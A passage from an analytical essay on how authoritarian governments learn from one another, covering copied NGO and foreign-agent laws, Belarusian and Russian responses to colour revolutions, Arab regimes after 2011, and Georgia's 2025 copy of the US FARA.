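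Speed can also suggest learning, but it is weak evidence on its own. Zavyalova and Hartwell argue in *Autocracy Is on the Move and Becoming More Resilient* that Georgia's government is replicating the Russian model in less time than Russia took. A government that moves faster may well have skipped some trial and error by studying another government's, but it may also have been in more of a hurry.

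Reversals could be a better test. Protests made Ukraine quickly drop its 2014 law, Ethiopia repealed its law in 2019 after its politics changed, and a European court ruling forced Hungary to abandon its law in 2020. If governments learn from failure as well as success, each reversal should have made similar regimes more cautious for a while. Glasius and colleagues could hardly test this, because their data stop in 2016 and governments almost never revoked the measures in their survival analysis. The three reversals that Pousadela lists did not stop the laws from spreading more widely, but they may have slowed the spread in particular places.

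### Matching the text of laws

Matching text is the strongest evidence of copying. A shared shock might lead two frightened governments to ban foreign money independently, but it is unlikely to lead both to the same odd exception in the same words. For example, the laws in Bahrain and Oman both ban associations from receiving money from abroad and require permission to send it, but exempt books and leaflets from the need for permission.

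Glasius and colleagues identified 31 laws restricting NGOs in the Middle East and Africa and read the 26 available in English. Twenty of those 26, from fifteen countries, resembled a foreign law closely enough to suggest copying. Drafters combined local legal traditions with clauses from one or more foreign laws rather than copying any law wholesale. Ethiopia, for example, borrowed from both Egypt and Uganda. These similarities are much better evidence that governments copy specific measures than the study's regressions are, though they come from only two regions.

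In *Authoritarian legal harmonization in the post-Soviet space*, Lemon and Antonov (2020) used software to compare 34 laws and decrees from Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Laws on extremism, terrorism and police surveillance, which governments use against political opponents, were the most alike. Russia was usually the innovator, but not always.

Goble (2019) reported figures that Lemon had posted on Twitter for counter-terrorism laws alone. The share copied word for word from Russia was 79 per cent in Kyrgyzstan and 56 per cent in Tajikistan, but only four or five per cent in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. A shared fear of terrorism would not produce such a difference. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan are the poorest of the five Central Asian states and depend most on Russia, so at least three explanations are possible. Their governments may have admired Russia's methods,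 wanted to please Moscow, or lacked the staff to draft their own laws.

Fergana's *40% of Kyrgyz draft laws copy and paste from Russian legislation* describes an investigation that compared Kyrgyz bills with Russian laws and found similar articles in two in five. Seventeen bills were practically complete copies. One bill, on protecting children from harmful information, reproduced 20 of its 22 articles in full. The member of parliament who proposed it left the phrase "federal agency" in another bill, although Kyrgyzstan has no federal agencies. Mistakes like this show where the text came from, but they also suggest that nobody studied it very carefully, so the copying may have involved little learning.

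Matching words can also come from a common source. Bader (2014), in *Democracy Promotion and Authoritarian Diffusion*, found that post-Soviet election laws borrowed extensively from Russian laws and from older Soviet ones. Two countries that kept the same Soviet clause will match even if neither looked at the other. Countries that used the same template will match too, and Lemon and Antonov point to the Inter-Parliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which was set up to harmonise laws across the region.

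Bader's study also bears on whether rulers use published analysis. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Venice Commission, a body of legal experts, had recommended improvements to these election laws to the officials who could use the advice. Most governments routinely disregarded the recommendations and went on borrowing from Russia. But the experts wanted fair elections, which many of these rulers did not, so the case is weak evidence of how rulers would treat analysis that served their purposes.

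Software can also miss copying. Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues note in *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (2026) that existing tools compare texts character by character and so overlook paraphrases. Their paper introduces a set of legal paragraphs for testing whether language models can detect changes in meaning. If a government rewrote a foreign law in its own words, existing tools would make the law look original, so the low figures for Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan may partly reflect more careful drafting.

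Similar wording doesn't prove a shared purpose either. *Measuring Repression through Restrictions on Civil Society*, a book chapter updated in January 2026, observes that this kind of crackdown looks like standard regulation. A clause requiring annual accounts may be used for repression in one country and for routine bookkeeping in another.

### From copied laws to published analysis

Researchers use process tracing to find out why officials copied a text, reconstructing the decision step by step from documents and interviews. In *Mimicking the Mad Printer*, Waller (2021) examines a Russian law against "homosexual propaganda" and the copycat versions that politicians debated in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Georgia, and concludes that domestic political incentives and international factors combined to produce them. Process tracing can also test claims of outside pressure. In a report on foreign-agent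 laws, The Kyiv Independent found that Russia had clearly supplied the inspiration and even the wording, but found no hard evidence that Moscow had directed their adoption.

Glasius and colleagues did not trace how lawmakers learned of the laws they copied. A lawmaker may have found the text online or received it from a foreign colleague or a lawyer. In each case, the text was another government's law rather than published analysis.

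A scholar's finding would leave much fainter traces. If a ministry read an article on protest camps and cleared a square a night earlier as a result, no law would repeat the article's wording. Regressions would not detect the article's influence either, because they are designed to find countries following their neighbours, and a published article is available everywhere at once. If officials in twenty capitals read it in the same year and acted on it, the yearly terms would remove its effect along with that of every other worldwide shock.

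## Case studies from interviews and official records: responses to the colour revolutions and the Arab Spring

To find out what an official read before making a decision, researchers have to interview people close to the decision or obtain internal government documents, because statistics cannot show this. Hall interviewed experts on Belarus, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine, and specialists on the Middle East have pieced together a comparable account of the Arab Spring in 2011. The governments they describe often studied uprisings abroad but relied mostly on their own diplomats, police forces and past mistakes.

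### How Hall studied four governments

Hall's book covers roughly 2000 to 2021. He interviewed experts individually, kept them anonymous, and combined the interviews with press reports and other scholars' work. His stated method is process tracing. A complete case would show officials hearing of an event, drawing a lesson from it, proposing a measure for that reason and then carrying it out. If one of these steps is missing, the measure may have had another cause.

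Few of Hall's cases show every step. He admits that mapping the networks through which elites learn involves guesswork, and that most learning probably happens where no information can be found. One interviewee told him that much of the discussion takes place in state sanatoria. When Nikolai Patrushev ran Russia's security service, he regularly held meetings while watching Dynamo Moscow play ice hockey.

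Nadja Douglas, who reviewed the book for H-Soz-Kult, an online forum for historians, praises the research but doubts that Hall did process tracing, because his chapters do not set out the evidence in a causal or temporal order. The codes he uses in place of interviewees' names also hide where and when he spoke to them, so readers cannot tell whether someone was describing last month's events or looking back ten years. Douglas's most serious objection is that regimes do not necessarily learn from each other just because their officials have opportunities to meet.

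Even so, Hall's approach improves on earlier work by at least trying to identify the people who could have passed a lesson from one government to another. *Can authoritarian regimes learn?*, an earlier thesis on Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, argues that learning best explains why the four regimes used similar tactics and institutions, which were unlikely to have appeared in each country independently.

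### The KDB's dossier on colour revolutions

Belarus is Hall's strongest case. Its president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, and Slobodan Milošević visited each other regularly until Milošević fell in 2000, and protesters in Belgrade shouted that Lukashenka would be next. Hall describes Belarus in the following years as a testing ground for ways to stop a colour revolution.

One response was to use lethal force, as Uzbek forces did in May 2005 when they killed large numbers of people in the city of Andijon. Hall calls this the first successful effort to counter a colour revolution and cites a claim that it made the Uzbek president a hero to other post-Soviet leaders, including Vladimir Putin. Douglas thinks this goes too far, because experts still dispute what the Andijon protests were about. Most of the other regimes lacked Uzbekistan's capacity for violence or could not risk the consequences if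 news of a massacre got out.

The same year, the KDB, the Belarusian security service, compiled a dossier on earlier colour revolutions and on protests in Belarus. The dossier focused on Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, and Hall says it allowed the regime to devise tactics against protesters. Few other documents come as close to showing a regime learning, because the KDB wrote this one to draw lessons.

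Hall says that staff at the Belarusian embassy in Kyiv gathered the information, but the evidence for this is weaker. Three interviewees argued that most embassies would have sent people to the Maidan, Kyiv's central square, and that Belarusians were certainly among them. This is a sensible inference about how embassies work, but it is not testimony from anyone who wrote or received a report. Elsewhere in the chapter, Hall says the diplomats were "allegedly" on the streets taking notes.

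If he is right, the regime relied on its own observers for information about a revolution that journalists and scholars were also describing in print. The compilers may also have used published material. Gene Sharp's manuals on nonviolent resistance would be an obvious inclusion, since the protesters had used them, but Hall's introduction mentions only the embassy as a source.

The regime's public statements at the time were about foreign plots. On 12 May 2005, Patrushev told the Russian parliament that the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy, had met in Bratislava to discuss further "velvet revolutions" and had $5 million to finance opposition movements. RFE/RL reported that the Belarusian service quickly echoed him and claimed to have already thwarted some of these plans. In November its head, Stsiapan Sukharenka, accused the United States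 of wanting a change of power in Belarus modelled on the colour revolutions, according to the human rights group Viasna (2005). These statements show that the two services were preoccupied with the revolutions, but not that anyone had studied them, because the accusations would have been useful as a pretext either way.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the Belarusian authorities spent 2005 trying to pre-empt an uprising like the colour revolutions at the presidential election due in 2006. In a volume by Goujon, Silitski and Rontoyanni (2005), the Belarusian political scientist Vitali Silitski called the government's reaction "the Orange fear". In this case the scholars were learning from the regime, which had already adopted its methods when they described them.

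The government was also using some of those methods before the Orange Revolution. *Was There a Quiet Revolution?* (Korosteleva 2009) dates the campaign that shut down most political NGOs to 2003–5, so events in Ukraine can explain at most why the campaign continued.

### Protest policing in Minsk, 2006 and 2010

Despite the dossier, the authorities handled the 2006 election badly by their own standards. Korosteleva reports that between 10,000 and 35,000 people gathered in central Minsk on election night, compared with 2,000 or 3,000 after the 2001 election. Between 150 and 200 of them camped on the square for five freezing days, while police stopped outsiders from bringing food. Riot police removed them on 24 March. In all, police arrested between 500 and 1,000 people, and courts sentenced 392. Western states responded with more sanctions.

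In December 2010, after the next presidential election, security forces moved in quickly and kept protesters from settling in the centre. Hall, citing two interviewees, calls the speed and force of this crackdown a direct lesson from 2006. This is one of his more convincing cases, because the same government faced the same problem in the same city and changed what had gone wrong. But Korosteleva, writing before the 2010 election, already thought the regime was turning to force more often, so the crackdown may partly have continued a trend.

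It is also hard to say how much the tactics mattered. Silitski attributed Lukashenka's survival largely to pre-emption, which meant acting against challengers before they became dangerous. Lukashenka rewrote the constitution, promoted an official version of national history, spread state ideology through workplaces, attacked his opponents directly and looked for allies abroad. Korosteleva accepts most of this but thinks the regime improved its defences in response to challenges, not in advance. She also stresses that many Belarusians supported their president. In surveys from 2006, 65 per cent considered him legitimate and 57 per cent completely disapproved of the protesters' actions. Cheap energy and loans from Russia helped him keep paying wages and pensions. With that much support, he might have survived 2006 even if the police had been less effective.

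### Talks, training and Russian research

Hall writes that many of the Kremlin's first measures against colour revolutions, in the mid-2000s, came from direct dialogue with Belarus. Vladimir Gel'man, another scholar of Russian politics, argues that when the Kremlin faced protests in 2011–12, it also copied what Belarus had done in 2010. Both claims contradict the common view that Moscow hands down instructions to weaker neighbours, and Hall thinks lessons passed in all directions.

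The anti-terrorist centre of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which links most of the former Soviet republics, holds exercises to develop tactics for dealing with protesters. Joint training is better evidence of instruction than a meeting between ministers, because the trainees are the people who will use the tactics. Hall suspects that the equivalent centre of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, does the same, but says there is little evidence. Regional bodies also collect their members' legislation, so officials in one country can look up another's laws online.

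Viktar Sheiman, head of Lukashenka's administration, visited China and met Communist Party officials, and a week later Belarus tightened its law on internet access. Belarus had probably begun drafting the law before he left, since a week is very little time to write one. During protests in Moldova in 2015–16, the Ukrainian ambassador met interior ministry staff to discuss the Euromaidan, the protests that had brought down Yanukovych. The ambassador's own government had come to power because of those protests, so governments evidently do not need to share a fear of revolution to exchange information about one.

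Russia learned from its own experience too. Heavy-handed policing in the provinces had led to more protests in the capital, so the interior ministry changed how it handled crowds in Moscow and St Petersburg. Hall also traces Putin's macho public image to the damage his reputation suffered when the submarine *Kursk* sank in 2000. After the Euromaidan, various pro-Kremlin groups merged into a movement called the anti-Maidan. Hall considers this a direct lesson from Kyiv, and the movement's name strongly supports that reading.

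State employees in Russia also write analysis. A Russian slide presentation on the "colour scenario" of a coup covers both how to organise one and how to counter it. Its compilers quote Vladislav Surkov, then deputy head of Putin's administration, as saying that a technology of coups now existed and that schools taught it. An official who believed this had good reason to find out what those schools taught. In *Цветные революции на постсоветском пространстве (2003–2022 гг.)* ("Colour revolutions in the post-Soviet space"), Kazakov and Konovalov (2025), who work at a law institute of the interior ministry, compare successful and failed attempts. Their article came out two decades after the first countermeasures, so it cannot have inspired them, but it could affect what future police officers learn.

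### Russia, China and the Soviet collapse

*Diffusion-Proofing* (Koesel and Bunce, 2013) compared how Russia and China responded to the colour revolutions and the Arab Spring, and found that both governments took similar pre-emptive measures after both waves. If rulers reacted mainly to nearby upheavals in regimes like their own, Russia would have done most after Ukraine, and neither government would have done much after Egypt.

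This seems to conflict with Bank and Edel's finding that regimes learn mainly from close and similar cases, though a ruler can be alarmed by a distant revolution and still ask his neighbours how to respond. The similarity between Moscow's and Beijing's responses does not show that they learned from each other, since both were reacting to the same events.

The Chinese Communist Party's study of the Soviet collapse was slower and more scholarly. In *China's Communist Party*, David Shambaugh (2008) describes more than a decade of work by party institutes and state academies. Analysts at first blamed Mikhail Gorbachev and Western subversion. Later they gave more weight to faults that had built up over decades, such as a rigid ideology, a stagnant economy and a party that had lost touch with the population. Shambaugh connects this work to the Central Committee's September 2004 decision on improving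 the party's capacity to govern.

Hall attributes China's mixture of a state-controlled market economy, political reforms and nationalism to the lessons of the Soviet collapse. This overstates the collapse's effect on the economy, because China's market reforms began in 1978, thirteen years before the Soviet Union broke up.

The Chinese researchers had access to foreign scholarship. *Revolution from Above* (1997), by the American economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir, appeared in Chinese in 2002. Kotz and Weir argued that much of the Soviet elite had abandoned the system because they expected to do better under capitalism. That argument suited anyone in Beijing who wanted stricter discipline for officials, as Tocqueville's work later did. But the researchers also knew from experience how a communist party governs, and they had lived through the protests of 1989.

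In a January 2013 speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* published in 2019, Xi Jinping blamed the Soviet collapse on the wholesale rejection of Soviet history, of Lenin and of Stalin, and on a party that no longer controlled its local organisations or its army. A Chinese leader could reach that conclusion without reading any Western scholarship. There is a good case that party researchers knew of foreign books on the collapse, which may have gradually affected how they explained it, but only a weak case that the leadership took its lessons from those books.

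### Arab regimes that had time to watch

Arab rulers had only weeks to study events in Egypt, far less than the years Chinese researchers had for the Soviet collapse. Mubarak fell on 11 February 2011, eighteen days after the protests against him began. In *Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience*, Heydemann and Leenders argue that learning at first favoured the protesters, who adapted methods from protesters in other countries. The advantage then moved to the surviving regimes, as they adjusted to those methods and saw how foreign governments were reacting. Several rulers concluded that their best chance was to repress the uprisings and wait for them to fail.

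Arab governments did not necessarily all learn the same thing from the early uprisings. Bank and Edel found that Algeria, Bahrain, Jordan and Syria, where protests started relatively late, took very different measures on repression, material benefits for the population, and legal reform. Governments can draw different lessons from one event, or draw the same lesson and be unable to act on it, as in Bahrain. But the variety is evidence against the idea that a single successful strategy spread across the region. In *The influence of Authoritarian Learning on Decision making in Authoritarian Regimes*, a paper on Morocco in 2011, Saliba points to the size of the threat and the type of challenger as other influences on the response.

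Where regimes did act alike, the reason is often unclear. Summarising research by more than a dozen scholars, Lynch (2016) reports in *How Arab Authoritarian Regimes Learned to Defeat Popular Protests* that several governments kept crowds out of public spaces and described protesters in remarkably similar language, as foreign-backed provocateurs or drug-addled criminals. These tactics may have been obvious enough for each government to adopt without learning from the others.

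Lynch also gives two examples that look like learning but probably were not. The political scientist Monica Marks traced the decision of Ennahda, Tunisia's Islamist party, to give up power in 2013. She found that it had more to do with Tunisian politics and the party's internal affairs than with the Egyptian army's recent overthrow of the Muslim Brotherhood, which many observers thought was the cause. Turkish officers did not need Egypt's example to know that a coup could work, because Turkey had a long history of successful coups.

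Lynch is more confident about narrower techniques. Arab security services had always watched dissidents, but they had to learn how to infiltrate and exploit social media. Rulers could also compare how foreign governments had responded to repression in Egypt, Bahrain and Libya, and estimate how much violence they could get away with. Leenders describes the process as "bricolage", meaning that threatened regimes assembled a response from pieces of other governments' methods and altered them for use at home.

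The Arab monarchies are the clearest example of direct contact. Sean Yom, another contributor to the research, found that they came together to defend themselves collectively and to share policies, material support and technical assistance. As with post-Soviet organisations, what the members learned is difficult to separate from what they received, because a monarchy whose neighbours send it money and troops may survive without learning anything.

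Russia was also watching. Patrushev visited Algiers in 2012, and Hall writes that he also went to Egypt and Morocco to discuss what had succeeded and what had failed. The choice of countries fits that purpose, since the Egyptian president had fallen while the Algerian and Moroccan rulers had not, but the purpose is still Hall's interpretation.

### Syria's lessons and its archives

Scholars describe Syria as learning from other regimes more often than they do any other Arab government. Heydemann (2013), in *Tracking the “Arab Spring”*, argues that Bashar al-Assad's government adapted to the uprising through authoritarian learning, and that other governments in the region were applying at least some of its methods. Earlier research had found that Assad's government studied Gaddafi's defeat in Libya.

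Heydemann and Leenders (2011), in *Resilient Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, argue that before the uprising, Syria and other Arab regimes had also adopted the language and techniques of Western programmes for promoting democracy. Those programmes supported civil society groups in the hope that they would press for reform, so Syria and Iran developed civil society groups that depended on the state. One of the Syrian groups was a development trust under Assad's wife. A government could copy this idea by watching foreign donors at work, without reading their strategy papers.

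Heydemann and Leenders published this paper in March 2011, the month mass protests began in Syria. They named Syria and Iran as perhaps the region's most resilient regimes and wrote that the popular overthrow of either seemed out of reach for the foreseeable future. They were right that Assad would not fall as quickly as Mubarak. But the paper would have reassured a Syrian official who read it that month, when he needed to be warned about the protests.

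Most claims about what the Syrian leadership learned rely on the order of events and on what outsiders could see. The government archives left behind after Assad's fall in December 2024 could provide a better test. A February 2011 memo on why Mubarak had lost control would support Heydemann and Leenders, and its sources would show whether the writer had relied on embassy cables, television or scholarship. Orders based on the 1982 campaign, when Hafez al-Assad's army crushed an uprising in Hama, would suggest instead that the regime had relied on its own past.

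### Wrong lessons and regimes that fell anyway

Yanukovych, who lost power after trying to avoid Kuchma's mistakes, also looked abroad for lessons. According to one of Hall's interviewees, when advisers gave him examples from European countries, he would often reply, "That's great, but what about Russia". Russia was a poor model for him, because Ukraine's rival patronage networks could turn on him together. In January 2014, with crowds already in the centre of Kyiv, his government passed repressive laws copied from Belarus and Russia. Ukraine soon dropped them, and he fled in February.

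Petro Poroshenko drew lessons from the mistakes of his predecessor, Yanukovych, but lost the presidential election of 2019. In Moldova, the businessman and politician Vladimir Plahotniuc studied how President Vladimir Voronin had lost power after protests in 2009, but had to leave the country in 2019. Neither case is a fair test of whether learning keeps autocrats in power, because a politician who learns a great deal can still lose a free election. Douglas objects to treating Moldova and Ukraine as authoritarian at all, because changes of government there generally followed free elections.

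Belarus is better evidence that a government practised at learning can still make mistakes. Lukashenka's government revived a Soviet law against "social parasites", but taxed the unemployed instead of sending them into internal exile as the Soviet Union had. The tax set off the first nationwide protests of his presidency. Hall argues that the government failed to learn from these protests and continued with similar policies, which helped cause the much larger protests of 2020.

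Lukashenka survived those protests too, but fifteen years after the KDB compiled its dossier, his position depended at least partly on support from Moscow. Putin quickly congratulated him on his disputed re-election. According to the Wilson Center's analysis of the crisis, the Kremlin wanted to avoid another Maidan and also saw a chance to put pressure on a weakened ally.

Heydemann and Leenders also include Tunisia and Egypt among the regimes that had modified their methods in response to foreign pressure for democracy, and concede that the events of 2011 showed the limits of this strategy. Assad's regime adapted for almost fourteen years after that, then collapsed in less than two weeks during a rebel offensive. The same measures can easily look like lessons well learned if a regime survives and like blunders if it falls.

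### Where the lessons came from

The table counts lessons in these case studies for which a scholar or interviewee has identified both the learner and the source. Some rest on a single anonymous interview, and several overlap.

| Route | Lessons | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Own country's past | Belarus on policing after 2006 and on taxing the unemployed; Russia on policing Moscow and on Putin's image; Yanukovych, Poroshenko and Plahotniuc on earlier leaders | 7 |
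| Events and practices abroad | Belarus on Serbia and Ukraine; Russia on the Euromaidan and on Belarusian policing; China on the Soviet collapse; Syria on Libya; later Arab regimes on Tunisia and Egypt | 6 |
| Talks and joint training | Russia with Belarus; Patrushev in North Africa; Sheiman in China; the Ukrainian ambassador in Moldova; post-Soviet police exercises; the Arab monarchies | 6 |
| Foreign laws and programmes | Ukraine's laws of January 2014; Russia's foreign-agent law; Russia's electoral system, originally copied from Germany; state-dependent civil society groups in Syria and Iran | 4 |
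| Published analysis as the main source | None | 0 |

None of the 23 lessons came mainly from published analysis. Such analysis probably contributed to one, the Chinese study of the Soviet collapse, and may have contributed to others, such as the KDB's dossier.

Hall looked for networks, so his methods were more likely to find meetings than reading. A visit to Algiers is reported on a website, while an official who reads an article at his desk may leave no trace. The interviewee who joked that 90 per cent of what to do is on Google was at least suggesting that officials use public sources. The count is therefore better evidence that regimes had many other sources to learn from than that they ignored scholars.

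The Chinese study also differs from most of the other cases in its timing. The researchers began after the Soviet Union had fallen, worked in institutes that existed to produce such studies, and could spend years on the question. An interior minister facing a mass protest is more likely to call someone who has dispersed one than to consult a study.

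## Trials, speeches and laws: Western writing on democracy promotion as blueprint and pretext

Officials seldom tell interviewers what they read, but they name texts freely in court, in parliament and on television. Iranian prosecutors did so at a mass trial in 2009, and Georgian politicians have quoted an American statute since early 2025. Most such references are pretexts. Governments have also used a few texts as blueprints, adopting a method or a set of clauses from them.

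Timing and detail help to distinguish a blueprint from a pretext. A blueprint has to exist before the measure, and the measure should include something distinctive that officials probably would not have devised themselves. A pretext can appear years after the measure. Officials who use one often misstate its argument, and they could usually replace it with another text. Secrecy is a weaker clue. Governments normally have reason to hide a blueprint, but Georgia advertised one.

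### Early accounts of the backlash

In January 2006, Vladimir Putin signed a law requiring NGOs in Russia to tell the government about their projects in advance. Carothers (2006), in *The Backlash Against Democracy Promotion*, treated it as part of a much wider trend in which politicians from China to Zimbabwe justified new limits on foreign aid to NGOs by citing the danger of a colour revolution at home.

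Carothers doubted that all of these governments were really afraid. The Russian and Chinese governments faced no serious challengers, and he thought the revolutions mostly gave them an excuse for what they were doing anyway. Putin had also backed the losing side in Ukraine's election, and blaming Washington for the Orange Revolution helped him explain away that embarrassing failure. Carothers thought some of the fear in smaller and weaker states was genuine.

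Western writing contributed to that fear. Some NGOs claimed a lot of credit for events in which they played a minor part, often to impress their funders, and some journalists described American programmes as the crucial factor. Carothers (2006) told the US Senate in *Responding to the Democracy Promotion Backlash* that the idea of the United States as a hidden guiding hand, which he called incorrect but seductive, had spread along with accounts of its support for opposition groups. He gave the Iraq war equal prominence as a cause of suspicion, so better-written accounts of the revolutions would not have prevented the backlash.

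Gershman and Allen (2006), in *The Assault on Democracy Assistance*, catalogued the measures, from obstacles to registration to fake NGOs run by the state. Both worked for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that many of these governments were attacking, so they had an interest in the dispute. They also observed that Russia had expelled the US Peace Corps and closed the Moscow office of an American labour organisation several months before Georgia's revolution of 2003. This weakens the simplest account, in which the revolutions started the crackdown, and suggests that the later revolutions made an existing campaign more aggressive.

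In Belarus, Western democracy promotion served as something closer to a blueprint. An edict of August 2005 banned foreign assistance, including seminars and conferences, for preparing elections, staging rallies, picketing, striking and producing campaign materials. The list resembles what foreign programmes supported, which suggests that its drafters had studied those programmes. They did not need published analysis to do this, because the programmes held their seminars openly and the KDB could attend.

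Gershman and Allen also describe Russian "political technologists", consultants who helped incumbents win elections. Some had previously worked or trained with American democracy-promotion groups. In this case a method probably did pass from democracy promoters to their opponents, but through training rather than through published writing.

Courts used evidence differently. Venezuelan prosecutors charged activists from Sumaté, an election-monitoring group, with conspiracy because it had accepted a grant from the Endowment for educating voters. The prosecutor argued that seeking a foreign government's support to intervene in the country's affairs went beyond ordinary politics. The grant proved that Sumaté had taken American money, but the government learned nothing from it about how to stay in power, so the grant served as a pretext.

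### The American law in Russia

The United States adopted its Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to counter Nazi propaganda. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, an agent must do certain work, such as political work, publicity, fundraising or lobbying officials, in the interests of a "foreign principal", which can be a foreign government, company or individual, among others. The agent must also act at the order or request, or under the direction or control, of such a principal or of a person whom the principal largely controls or funds.

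Russia's law of July 2012 borrowed the registration, the reporting and the name, but did not require the authorities to show that an NGO was acting for its foreign donor. An NGO had to register if it received foreign money and engaged in "political activity". A group that accepted a Swedish grant to protect a river and then petitioned for cleaner water could have to register. Later versions also covered individuals and anyone under foreign "influence". The label did more damage in Russian than in English because, as Hall notes in his *Introduction*, the Soviet authorities had used the term "foreign agents" in the 1930s for people they jailed and tortured.

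The American law was partly a blueprint and partly a pretext. Russia borrowed its legal form but removed the condition that most limited its reach, and Russian officials then defended their law by pointing to the American one. Russia would probably have restricted NGOs without the American law, since it had already done so in 2006, citing terrorism and money laundering instead.

FARA had a clearer effect in November 2017. Under pressure from the US Justice Department, the company behind the American channel of the Russian state broadcaster RT registered as a foreign agent. Within two weeks Putin signed a law extending foreign-agent status to media outlets, which Moscow presented as retaliation. FARA's text had been public for almost eighty years, so the timing of the Russian law was due to FARA's enforcement against RT.

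### Georgia's translation

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, withdrew a foreign-agent bill in 2023 after large protests and passed a similar one in 2024. In February 2025, its parliamentary leader, Mamuka Mdinaradze, announced a verbatim copy of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA).

Civil.ge's *GD Registers “Exact Copy” of FARA in Parliament* reports that the bill still mentioned Congress, the Library of Congress and the President of the United States when it reached parliament. Parliament's legal department pointed out that these references did not fit Georgia. The bill's sponsor, Archil Gorduladze, had kept them on purpose. According to InterPressNews' *Archil Gorduladze*, he said that translating even "U.S. President" would stop anyone from insinuating that the American rules were different.

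In Kyrgyzstan, a stray reference to a "federal agency" showed that someone had copied the text carelessly. The sponsors of Georgia's law copied foreign terms openly, partly so that they could show critics the match.

The version that parliament adopted on 1 April 2025 replaced the American institutions with Georgian ones. The table compares its main terms with the earlier laws.

| | United States (FARA) | Russia, 2012 | Georgia, 2024 | Georgia, 2025 |
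|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Individuals and organisations | NGOs | NGOs and media outlets | Individuals and organisations |
| Required foreign link | Acting for a foreign principal | Any foreign funding, plus political activity | More than 20% of funding from abroad | Acting for a foreign principal, but more broadly defined |
| Longest prison term | 5 years | 2 years | None | 5 years |
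| Enforced by | Justice Department | Justice Ministry | Justice Ministry | Anti-Corruption Bureau |

Much of the copying is literal. The Expert Council on NGO Law's *Opinion on the Law of Georgia “Foreign Agents Registration Act”* (2025), an analysis for a Council of Europe body, goes through the Georgian law clause by clause. Agents must file, within 48 hours, two copies of material they distribute, as in the United States. The definition of printed matter still makes an exception for the typewriter. The American maximum fine of $10,000 became 10,000 lari, or about €3,200.

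Some of the changes widen the law. FARA covers people who act at the request of somebody whom a foreign principal largely funds. As the Expert Council reads the Georgian version, a group is linked to a foreign principal simply by getting most of its funding from it, though the group must still do one of the listed activities in the principal's interest. FARA's definition of an "information-service employee" refers to people who furnish, disseminate or publish information about foreign countries, while the Georgian definition refers to collecting it, which could include ordinary research. The Council worked from an unofficial translation, so a small difference like "collecting" may have arisen in translation back into English.

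Georgia took the text of FARA but not the American practice in applying it. CPJ's *Georgia parliament very close to making harsher ‘foreign agent’ bill a law* (2025), a statement by a press-freedom group, notes that the United States has rarely applied FARA to media and civil society groups. According to Civil.ge's *Venice Commission Slams Georgia’s Foreign Funding Laws, Calls for Repeal, Revision*, the Commission made the related point that a statute's effect also depends on case law and on the institutions that apply it, and found that Georgia's Anti-Corruption Bureau lacked adequate guarantees of independence.

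### Whether Georgia needed FARA

Georgian Dream clearly knew the American law, FARA, and used its clauses, so this is a case of instruction as well as pretext. The argument that the law was decisive is weaker, because the party had already introduced two bills with the same purpose. In 2023 Irakli Kobakhidze, now prime minister, called FARA a "complete disaster" that the Georgian parliament would never tolerate. Either he later changed his mind about the law's merits or the party chose it for other reasons.

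The party's official reason was that the 2024 law had not worked. Meduza's *Georgian parliament approves new foreign agents law modeled after America's FARA* (2025) quotes an explanatory note in which the sponsors complained that most foreign-funded groups preferred paying penalties to registering. That is a plausible motive for a harsher law, and FARA was a ready-made one, with prison terms and coverage of individuals. But the sponsors could have added a prison term to the 2024 law without using FARA as a model.

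1TV's *Georgian ruling party to implement U.S. FARA law verbatim* reports that Mdinaradze also promised to repeal the 2024 law once the new one passed. But in September 2026, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner observed that the two laws were operating side by side, according to The Messenger's *Council of Europe Rights Commissioner Challenges Georgia's Foreign Agents Law* (2026). The government would have had little use for both if it had only wanted the American system.

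Some of the most damaging measures had no American model, in FARA or elsewhere. Georgia now requires foreign donors to get official approval before making a grant, and in 2025 the authorities froze the accounts of 12 independent groups. One group told Human Rights Watch that the freeze had hurt it more than any other measure, according to The Messenger's *Human Rights Watch* (2026). Without FARA, Georgia's civil society groups would probably have faced much the same pressure under a differently worded law.

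### The American aid cuts of 2025

The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and by March it had cancelled about 83 per cent of the programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Administration officials accused the agency of waste and political meddling, so governments that had long said the same about American aid could now quote US officials.

When Mdinaradze announced the Georgian bill, he claimed that the new US administration had acknowledged that America funded unrest and revolutions, including in Georgia. In their explanatory note, the bill's sponsors also cited statements by the administration about misused aid. The Expert Council found that the note neither identified those statements nor offered any evidence about Georgia. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government appointed a commissioner to investigate which Hungarian organisations had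 received USAID money.

Georgia tightened its laws just as American funding was being withdrawn. If that funding had been the real danger, its withdrawal should have made new restrictions less urgent. European donors were still active, so a government afraid of foreign funding had some reason to continue, but the timing suggests that Georgian Dream saw an opportunity more than a growing threat.

The cuts also show that a pretext depends little on what its source intended. In 2025, governments used American criticism of support for democracy abroad as proof of a plot, just as they had used the support itself for two decades.

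### RAND's *Extending Russia*

Think-tank strategy papers are even easier to present as plans, because they set out what a government could do. The best-known example is *Extending Russia*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2019. RAND is an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, and the US Army sponsored this report. James Dobbins and his co-authors assessed ways to make Russia overextend itself, including sanctions, more weapons for Ukraine and support for political change in Belarus. They rated each option's benefits, its costs and risks, and its chance of success.

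After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian officials and media presented the RAND report as proof that Washington had planned the conflict. RAND replied in a note on the report's web page that Russian entities and people sympathetic to the invasion had mischaracterised the research.

RAND's complaint is largely justified, because quoting the options without their ratings makes warnings look like recommendations. Dobbins and his co-authors warned that the United States would have to calibrate any increase in military aid to Ukraine carefully to avoid provoking a much wider war, in which Russia's proximity would give it an advantage. They thought promoting liberalisation in Belarus would probably fail and could provoke a strong Russian response.

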